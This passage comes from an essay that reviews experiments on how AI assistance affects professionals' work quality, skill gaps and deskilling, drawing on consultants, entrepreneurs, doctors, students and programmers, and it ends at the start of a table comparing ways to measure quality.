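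About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 subtasks, such as dividing customers into market segments and drafting a press release. Graders who didn't know which consultants had used AI gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to work done without AI and 5.7 to work done with it. A third group, which had AI and a short introduction to writing prompts, averaged 5.9. Consultants with AI were also about 25% faster.

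Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants who scored in the lower half on a practice task improved by 31% with AI, while those in the upper half improved by 11%. This probably overstates how much AI narrowed the gap, because it compares people with their own earlier scores. Low scores are partly bad luck, so the lower half would tend to catch up somewhat even without AI. Practice scores were a weak predictor of later ones, since a consultant who scored one point higher in practice scored only about 0.17 points higher on the main task.

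The other half of the consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders changed how the data should be interpreted. GPT-4 tended to miss the significance of these notes.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| AI | 70.6% |
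| AI and an introduction to prompting | 60% |

Access to AI made these consultants less accurate at work they were trained to do. The introduction to prompting may have reduced their accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

Wrong answers written with AI were also persuasive. Graders who had not been told the correct answer scored each recommendation for how coherent and convincing it was. Incorrect recommendations written with AI scored roughly 7 out of 10, higher than the 6.0 average for correct ones written without it. A manager who judged the reports by how well they were argued would often have preferred an incorrect one.

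This is a problem for a simple version of the IG explanation. These consultants were working in their own field, and most could solve the case unaided, yet many accepted a bad answer. Being able to judge a draft only helps people who take the time to do it. The consultants with AI spent 18% to 30% less time on the case, which suggests that some of them didn't read it carefully enough.

The result shows that this can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers used only one such case and had tested and revised it until GPT-4 could not easily solve it. A current model might well notice the clue in the interviews. The participants were also early in their careers, and more senior consultants might have been more suspicious.

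### Kenyan business owners who had to choose among suggestions

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI advice on small businesses in Kenya, a setting in which nobody could say in advance which advice was right. In 2023 they gave 322 of 640 entrepreneurs, chosen at random, a GPT-4 assistant that answered business questions over WhatsApp. The rest received ordinary training guides. The entrepreneurs reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the assistant was introduced and four afterwards.

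The assistant had no clear effect on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, and those above the median did about 15% better. The loss is fairly well established (*p* = 0.02 after correcting for several comparisons), but the gain is less certain (*p* = 0.09).

The weaker and stronger halves of the entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that weaker entrepreneurs were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while stronger ones tended to choose suggestions that suited their business.

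The same advice can help one business owner and hurt another. Suppose half the assistant's suggestions would raise profit by 10% and half would lower it by 10%, and each owner follows one. An owner who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains 6% on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), while one who picks a good suggestion 20% of the time loses 6%. If every suggestion were good, both would gain 10%. The gap between the owners comes from the bad suggestions, so a better assistant would narrow it mainly by making fewer of them.

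However, business success isn't the same as expertise. A successful owner may have the cash to try suggestions that a struggling owner can't afford. A struggling owner may also cut prices because the rent is due, not because they misjudged the advice. The study supports the idea that choosing well matters, but it can't fully separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of money.

### When AI helps outsiders catch up

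*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials at a university, suggests that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, and widens the gap when users have to decide for themselves what to accept. This would explain why experiments have found both effects.

The reliability of the AI's output probably matters more than who decides whether to use it. Novices in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues were also free to ignore the AI's suggestions, but they could safely accept most of them because the AI had learned from the firm's best agents. IG's participants may also have been able to rely on the AI when they planned their articles, but not when they wrote them.

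How people use the tool also matters. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) in which experts and non-experts wrote advertisements alone, from an AI draft, or with AI feedback on their own draft. Non-experts who got feedback closed the gap with the experts. Experts who started from an AI draft did worse than experts who worked alone. So AI may supply some of the judgment that outsiders lack if they ask it for criticism rather than a finished text. IG's technology specialists might have kept their calls to action if they had asked the tool to review their edits.

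An experiment at BCG also seems more encouraging about distant fields than IG's. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues describe how consultants used GPT-4 for data-science tasks that it couldn't complete by itself. BCG (2024) concluded that AI let people take on work beyond their existing skills, as long as the tool was capable of that kind of work. But the experiment compared the consultants with 44 data scientists who had no AI, so it shows whether outsiders with AI can match specialists without it, not whether specialists with the same tool would still be ahead. IG's experiment is the stricter test because its web analysts also had AI.

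Nobody seems to have repeated the IG experiment yet. A related 2026 experiment, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, examined how university students use AI to learn and apply unfamiliar technical material under time pressure. The participants were all students, so it can't show whether outsiders with AI catch up with specialists. The experiment in Argentina by Cruces and colleagues can't show this either, because its task required no specialist knowledge.

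### Would a stronger model remove the gap?

Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. How far it moves depends on what the technology specialists were doing wrong.

If a newer model wrote drafts worth 4.5 out of 5, people who pasted the draft unchanged would score 4.5, and web analysts could beat them by at most half a point, and probably by much less, since there would be little left to fix. But if people's edits lowered the score by half a point, as they may have done at IG, they would score 4.0 while the web analysts scored at least 4.5, so the gap would be as wide as before. In that case IG would gain more from telling its developers to leave the draft alone than from buying a better model.

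A better tool could also help prevent bad edits to its drafts. Some of the bad edits at IG broke fairly simple rules, such as keeping the article long enough for search engines and including a call to action. IG could write those rules into the tool's instructions and have it warn anyone who breaks them. Tone and emphasis are harder to reduce to rules, though a model that had learned from the web analysts' best articles might pick up much of that too.

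A current model could plausibly close most of the gap for articles like IG's. This is less likely for work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. At BCG, graders found wrong recommendations written with AI more convincing than correct ones written without it. If a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, people may also have less reason to look for them.

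## Does a person improve the AI's work? An experiment with professionals

We can't tell from IG's published scores whether people improved or spoiled the AI's drafts, because the scores don't include a grade for the drafts alone. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compares AI output alone with the work people produced using it, in an experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers.

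Merali randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. The models differed in age and in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable. Participants did tasks from their own profession, which took 26 minutes on average. People with more than five years' experience in the field graded the results from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for a submission that scored at least 2, and another $15 if it scored at least 5.

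Five of the nine tasks were self-contained, meaning that the instructions included everything a person needed to write a short memo. In one, an analyst had to say whether a grocery website should adopt a new checkout page. Of the 1,000 shoppers who saw the old page, 12.5% made a purchase, compared with 14.2% of the 1,000 who saw the new one. The difference is 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3, so a good memo would say that the test hadn't shown the new page to be better. The other four tasks involved long documents, spreadsheets or charts, and the models in the experiment were chatbots that could only read and write text.

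### Grades stayed flat as the models improved

On the self-contained tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Merali also had models do these tasks alone and had their answers graded by the same criteria.

| | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5 to just over 6 | about 4.3 |

People working with a weaker model did better than both people alone and the model alone. With the strongest models, people still did better than those without AI, but worse than the model alone.

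Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the grades of models working alone by 0.51 points. The same increase changed the grades of people using the models by −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.33 to +0.27. The two slopes differ by 0.54, with a margin of about 0.43, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. That calculation treats the 109 AI answers as independent, although they came from only 11 models.

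The size of the gap for the strongest models is less certain. Each model gave about ten answers, so its average could easily be off by a point, and the highest of the 11 averages is probably partly due to luck. The line Merali fitted to all the AI answers gives a grade of only 5.0 at 10^26 operations, around the scale of the largest training runs of the time. The strongest models may therefore have been less than one point better than the people using them, rather than nearly two.

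Another regression in the paper mixes the benefit of better models with the benefit of having any model, because it counts people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. In that regression, grades on these tasks rise by 0.032 points for each month later that a model came out, which seems to contradict the flat result. But if the average model came out two years after November 2022, the 0.82-point gap between people with and without AI would by itself produce a slope of 0.034 points per month.

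### Did people spoil good answers?

Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the strongest models' work. An analyst might delete the warning about the checkout test because the manager wants a clear recommendation. IG's technology specialists may have done something similar to marketing drafts. But the grades are also consistent with participants never having received a good answer to degrade. Someone who asks a chatbot a few narrow questions may not see the memo it would have written from the full instructions.

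They may also have used the models only for help with wording or structure, which weak models already did well. Every model would then have helped about equally, and grades would have stayed flat. Participants rated their use of the AI at 3.59 out of 5 on average, so refusal wasn't widespread, but we can infer little from this rating about what they used it for.

The results fit less well with the idea that some people pasted the AI's answer and the rest ignored it. If half had done each, grades would have risen by about 0.26 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is barely consistent with the data. This idea also can't explain why people with weaker models scored higher than either those models or people working alone.

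The times suggest that most participants didn't just paste in the AI's output. Among paid submissions for all nine tasks, the average time was 26.7 minutes without AI and 25.0 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet average base earnings per minute were 50% higher with AI. Both figures would be about right if one in thirteen people with AI finished in two minutes and everyone else worked at the usual pace. Merali's adjusted estimate is an 81% rise in earnings per minute, but that doesn't mean the typical person worked 81% faster.

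Lack of incentive is a weak explanation for low grades with strong models. A participant could have pasted a strong model's memo, probably earned the bonus, and finished within minutes. The bonus gave no reason to improve a 5 to a 6, but the average grade was below 5. One rule may have encouraged needless rewriting. Merali withheld pay for grades of 0 or 1, which typically meant that the participant had ignored the instructions or that there was "evidence of bot usage". Anyone who thought the rule covered text that sounded like AI had a reason to rewrite the model's memo, but the paper doesn't report how Merali explained the rule to participants.

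Graders may also have favoured the AI's style. Merali doesn't say whether they knew which answers came from a model working alone. A fixed preference for AI style would raise the grades of all those answers, so it could explain part of the gap seen with the strongest models. It would not explain why people's grades didn't rise with better models, unless stronger models wrote more in the preferred style and people removed it.

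So the data make it unlikely that participants didn't use the models at all or lacked an incentive, but they can't distinguish bad editing from bad prompting or limited use. The experiment's website could monitor what participants did with the models, so the records needed to settle this may already exist. Comparing each submitted memo with everything the model wrote for that participant would show whether the model had produced a better answer.

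### Whether the participants were experts

The participants were working professionals, but the study doesn't establish that they were experts in these tasks. Merali recruited most of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and required a salary above $40,000 and at least a year in the field. About 90% of applicants failed the screening survey. Nearly half of those who remained had at least five years' experience, while Merali required graders to have more than five.

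The participants averaged 3.52 without AI, well below the 5 needed for a bonus. The details of the tasks were also unfamiliar, since the client was invented and nobody had dealt with it before or would again. The paper doesn't break down the grades for AI-assisted work by experience, so the most experienced participants could have improved the strongest models' answers while others made them worse.

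The choice of tasks also limits the result. The three-way comparison covers only tasks that a chatbot could finish from the instructions, so people had little to add. The four other tasks required a person to open documents or build a chart. On those tasks, AI raised grades by only 0.27 points, which could be due to chance.

### Doctors and AI on simulated cases

Medicine allows a comparison with people who have much longer training. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. The system decides what to ask about the patient, orders tests, and revises its theories as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

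The simulation in *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the illness. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", then answers questions from the AI or doctor and supplies test results from the full case record. When the AI or doctor gives a final diagnosis, another model scores it from 1 to 5 against the true one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

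| | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These figures come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the hard cases because they were puzzling. Some may have been in the underlying models' training data, but the emergency cases come from restricted hospital records, and the AI was far ahead on those as well.

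Giving one group of doctors reference materials addressed part of an earlier criticism. A 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had reported the system's first results on the hard cases, where 21 physicians scored 20% and the AI scored 85.5%. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the physicians had to work without textbooks, imaging resources or colleagues. In the new study, textbooks and online references narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47. But the doctors still worked alone, and Microsoft didn't test specialists, although generalists would normally refer patients with such puzzling diseases to them.

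Simulated cases also leave out much of what doctors do before they reason about a diagnosis. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it misleadingly, and the doctor may notice something during the examination that the patient never mentioned. In the simulation, another doctor has already noticed the relevant findings and written them down. If the AI or doctor orders a test that the record doesn't contain, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. The hard cases can't show how often the AI would suspect a rare disease in someone with a minor illness, and neither set measures whether patients got better.

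Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes a separate study that used records of real patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. There too, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. The AI's advantage is therefore less likely to depend on invented test results, although the model still worked from what hospital staff had recorded.

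Microsoft compared doctors and AI working separately, so its results don't show what would happen if a doctor reviewed the AI's diagnosis. Its planned hospital study will also compare the AI's assessments with physicians' independent ones. A doctor who is right 36% of the time could still improve the diagnoses of an AI that is right 83% of the time, provided the doctor knows when not to change them.

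### When a correction helps

Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of its right ones. The final accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h* − *ad*,

so the reviewer helps only if

*h*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The next table shows the result for a reviewer who corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones.

| AI alone | Corrected | Spoiled | After review |
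|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +15.0 | −5.0 | 60.0% |
| 75% | +7.5 | −7.5 | 75.0% |
| 83% | +5.1 | −8.3 | 79.8% |
| 95% | +1.5 | −9.5 | 87.0% |

The same person with the same habits improves a weak model's answers and harms a strong model's, much as in Merali's experiment. But if this reviewer spoiled only 2% of right answers, they would raise a model's accuracy from 83% to 86.4%, and would help any model that was right less than about 94% of the time. Avoiding needless changes therefore becomes more important for a reviewer as models improve.

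Experiments with older AI produced a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In Merali's study, people with the strongest models did better than people without AI but not better than the AI alone, which is the harder test.

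The losses were mostly in tasks where people had to make a decision, while tasks that involved creating something were more promising, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). Combining people with AI also tended to work better where people outperformed the AI alone. These two patterns predict opposite results for Merali's memos, because writing a memo is a creation task but the strongest models did it better than people. The combination did worse than those models alone, so the second pattern fit the memos better. AI was seldom better than professionals at that kind of writing in the years Vaccaro and colleagues covered, which may be why creation tasks looked so promising.

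People might do better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that past experiments gave participants little help in learning when to rely on the AI. Merali's participants had one practice attempt, which was enough to learn how the website worked, but they would have needed to see graded answers to learn which of their edits were mistakes.

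### What a person can add

A person is most likely to help when they know something the AI doesn't. In one of Merali's tasks, managers had to choose a steel supplier from a table of prices, delivery records and payment terms. At a real construction firm, the manager might also know that the cheapest supplier's best engineer had just left, and could reject a well-argued recommendation for that reason. The person may improve the result more by putting such facts in the request than by editing them in afterwards, because the AI can then take them into account throughout.

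Even when a person and an AI have the same information, the ability to spot errors matters, especially if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals and AI models did better than groups of only professionals or only models, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. If three diagnosticians are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right 78% of the time, compared with 70% if they all make the same errors.

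This is the clearest recent evidence that experts can add value to AI's work, but the experts gave their own diagnoses, which the researchers combined with the AI's by a rule, rather than revising the AI's answers. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may adopt its mistakes, and then their errors are no longer independent. Where an error would be serious, it may therefore be worth having the expert write down an answer before looking at the AI's, though this takes more of the expert's time than reading a draft.

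Another reason to involve a person is to have someone responsible for the outcome. Responsibility gives that person a reason to look for errors, though it doesn't give them new information or make them better at finding errors. It also gives the client or patient someone to hold accountable. In Merali's experiment, a bad memo could cost its writer at most $30 and harmed no real company. A consultant whose client would act on the memo might check it more carefully, or might rewrite a sound draft more cautiously to avoid blame.

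None of these experiments varied how much responsibility people had, so the effect of responsibility on quality is unknown. A person can take responsibility for a draft without rewriting it. If they check a strong model's memo and find nothing wrong, they can approve it unchanged. Otherwise, they can change only the parts where they can identify a specific error or information the model lacked.

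## Loss of skill after using AI: doctors, students and programmers

A reviewer can improve a strong model's work only by recognising its mistakes. People usually learn to recognise mistakes by doing the work themselves, so if AI takes over more of the work, they may become less able to check it.

Using AI could erode a skill or keep someone from learning it. A doctor who has found growths in the bowel for twenty years may get worse at it once AI starts pointing them out. This loss of an existing ability is called deskilling. A student who has AI solve the practice problems may never learn to solve them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the more visible problem, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. Deskilling should also be easier to fix, because the person can start practising again.

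Work that people do with AI doesn't show whether they have lost a skill or failed to learn one. If a chatbot raises a student's homework grade from 50 to 80, the student may have learned more than before, less, or nothing. Researchers therefore have to take the AI away and test what people can do alone.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect on skill as the difference between how well people decide after AI is taken away and how well they would have decided at that point if they had never had it. Comparing people's skill only before and after they used AI can be misleading. Suppose a trainee scores 20 on a test, works with AI for a year, and then scores 30 without it. If the trainee would have reached 35 by practising alone, AI reduced their improvement from 15 points to 10.

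### Polish doctors on days without AI

Most discussion of deskilling cites a study of colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

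Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

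| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons the records don't show. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

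The number of examinations in the study also rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra workload might explain the result. Doctors in a hurry could miss more, and the study had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. But the doctors' total workload may have risen by much less, because the study didn't count the screening examinations they had stopped doing.

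The detection rate with AI was also lower than expected. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials in which AI raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. If AI had helped that much and only the doctors' unaided work had suffered, the rate with AI should have been around 36%, not 25.3%. A change in patients or a heavier workload would explain why both rates were low. So would a loss of skill that also affected doctors' work with AI, since the doctor still has to bring a growth into view before the AI can mark it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors working without it had already lost skill from using it on other days.

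The five women among the doctors account for about two thirds of the overall fall. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women's high starting rate may have been partly luck, in which case it would probably have dropped anyway.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) mentions another objection, that two secondary measures didn't fall significantly, but neither result is strong evidence against a loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination dropped by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but doctors found only about six per 100 examinations, too few for the study to detect a moderate change.

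Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may have looked less carefully after getting used to AI detecting adenomas for them, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused. The effect on a patient examined without AI is the same either way, but lost attention should come back faster than lost skill.

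### Norwegian doctors after AI was gone

A Norwegian trial gives some evidence on whether any harm lasts, although it began in 2021, well before the Polish results came out, and its researchers expected AI to leave a lasting benefit. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

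| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. So a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible. AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

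The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which may have hidden some harm from AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once people stop using the tool. This would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But it would be little help to a hospital that plans to keep using AI, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones whenever the system was unavailable.

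The evidence from medicine is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study of clinicians, the Polish one. Little is also known about whether doctors who train with AI become good at working without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomized trials and found that AI raised detection while doctors were using it, but names the effect on their later unaided work as the priority for future research.

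### Students who practised with a chatbot

Learning is easier to study by experiment than deskilling, because a new skill can take minutes to learn, while an old one may take years to fade. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each 90-minute session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised on problems and then took an exam on very similar ones without help.

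The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook, while others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a GPT-4 tutor with safeguards. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints without giving away the answer.

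| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor with safeguards | 65% | 32% |

(The AI rows add the estimated effect of each tool to the average of the students without AI.)

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five points out of 100. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and avoided nearly all the harm, but it didn't improve exam scores either. Its effect on them was probably between three points worse and two points better. Tsipursky (2026) notes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that a school that looked only at the practice work might have concluded that both tools improved learning dramatically.

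The ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it the students' most common question, "What is the answer?" But the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that exam results were not clearly worse on problems where the chatbot tended to make logical errors, its most common kind of mistake. The researchers therefore think students did worse mainly because they asked for solutions instead of working them out. If so, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't have prevented the harm.

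Students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those who used the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A survey of students would therefore have been misleading about both tools.

The exam came right after practice, so it didn't measure how much students remembered months later. The experiment also used a model from 2023. A current chatbot would make fewer mistakes, but students could still copy its answers.

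### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the same idea on working programmers in a study for Anthropic. The 52 participants were given two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

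The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group took around 23 minutes on average and the other group around 25, but that difference could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks within the 35-minute limit, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

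The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total writing requests to the AI, which offset some of the time it saved on writing code.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
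|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Using AI to understand the code was therefore not associated with less learning, but it saved very little time. Those who had AI write everything were the fastest, but they finished only about five minutes sooner than the group without AI.

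These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the tool. More curious or capable programmers may ask more questions and would have done better on the quiz anyway. The quiz also came right after the task, so it didn't measure what people would know after using Trio for a month. Someone who delegates the first task may still learn the library later, when something breaks. But a coding agent that does whole tasks gives people even less reason to think about the code than this chatbot did, and Shen and Tamkin expect it to harm learning more.

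Experiments that require some people to work without AI are becoming hard to run. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 25 to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. Some developers in METR's studies were also unwilling to work without AI.

### Asking for answers or explanations

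A larger set of experiments shows how much of the difference between kinds of users may be a selection effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems, and some participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

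In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who hadn't. But the researchers had excluded anyone who did badly in the main part of the experiment, which removed more weak participants from the group that couldn't get answers from AI. They got a more reliable result when they repeated the experiment and excluded people based on a test taken beforehand. The gap then shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%).

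In the repeat, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, which suggests that asking for hints protects learning, but the 11-point gap could also reflect who chose to ask for hints, or chance. People who were offered AI and said they hadn't used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group that was never offered it. Neither group had help from AI, so most of that difference must come from who chose not to use it, or from chance.

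Payment in these experiments didn't depend on correct answers, and people who had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped more of the final problems. So some of the decline may reflect less effort rather than less ability, as with the Polish doctors.

Bastani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the way people use AI matters, because the researchers decided which students could get answers and which got hints. The comparison is imperfect because the tutor that gave hints also had the correct solutions. But the researchers found that the AI's wrong answers were probably not the main problem, which suggests that the hints made most of the difference.

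Using AI can also improve people's later work without it. Lira (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI wrote better on their own a day later. In a randomized experiment by Reyes, students given AI for one essay wrote with better style and relevance a week later without it. They had spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. The later gains were larger for students who had asked AI to explain concepts. Those who had asked it to write text produced better essays at first, but that improvement vanished when they wrote alone.

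A tool can raise someone's performance without changing their skill. Shen and Tamkin cite the experiment in which BCG's consultants did data-science tasks with GPT-4, and note that the consultants lost the extra ability when they no longer had the tool. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, describes this as "borrowing skills from the AI" in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). This does no harm to someone who never needed the skill, but a junior programmer who borrows it every day may not learn it in the years when programmers normally do.

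### Whether people still need the skill

Many people have become worse at finding their way since they started using satellite navigation, and few of them mind. If AI does a task well and is nearly always available, losing the ability to do the task without it may matter very little. People can use the time they once spent on practice for something more useful.

Loss of skill matters partly because tools fail or disappear. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software (not AI) for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a single case, but it covers a much longer period than any of the AI experiments.

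A better tool can make the loss of skill worse. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff and an automated checker look for errors together. When the checker is better, human skill adds less, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In their numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But when it first fails, the staff catch only 21.5%, compared with 75.0% at an organisation with a weaker checker.

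The better checker may still be worth having, because on those figures it catches more errors overall unless it is unavailable for more than about 19% of the work, even if staff don't regain their skill during a failure. Losing skill matters most where a single missed error could be disastrous, which is why US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days and nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter.

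The other answer is that people may need the skill to review AI's work even when nothing has failed. A doctor has to look for growths independently to catch one that the AI missed. A programmer who reviews AI code doesn't need to remember the exact wording of each command but needs to notice when the code is wrong, the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's AI users were weakest. This answer is weaker where AI already finds errors better than people do. Reviewers who change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse don't improve the work, even if they could once do it well by hand.

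People may also be able to stay good at judging work without producing much of it. Gan and Gan point out that simulations and designed exercises might replace routine practice, and that simulation has worked better than traditional training for some medical skills. An employer could, for instance, have programmers regularly search code for planted errors without using AI, while agents do most of the coding.

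A registered experiment, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, may help settle this. Junior and expert lawyers will draft parts of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, and do so again three months later. Graders won't know who had AI. If lawyers who use AI get worse at drafting without it but stay just as good at finding faults in a draft, their firms would have less reason to worry about the lost skill.

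## How to measure quality when output is cheap

The studies so far measured quality in seven main ways, and the choice of measure often decided the result. In METR's study, for example, AI patches scored more than twice as high on automated tests as in maintainers' reviews. A measure becomes less useful once AI makes it easy to satisfy without good work, as happened with elaborate prose in research papers.

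| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Cost | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind expert grading | Whether professionals think the work is good | Errors that don't show in the document | High, almost two hours per GDPval task | Polish the presentation |
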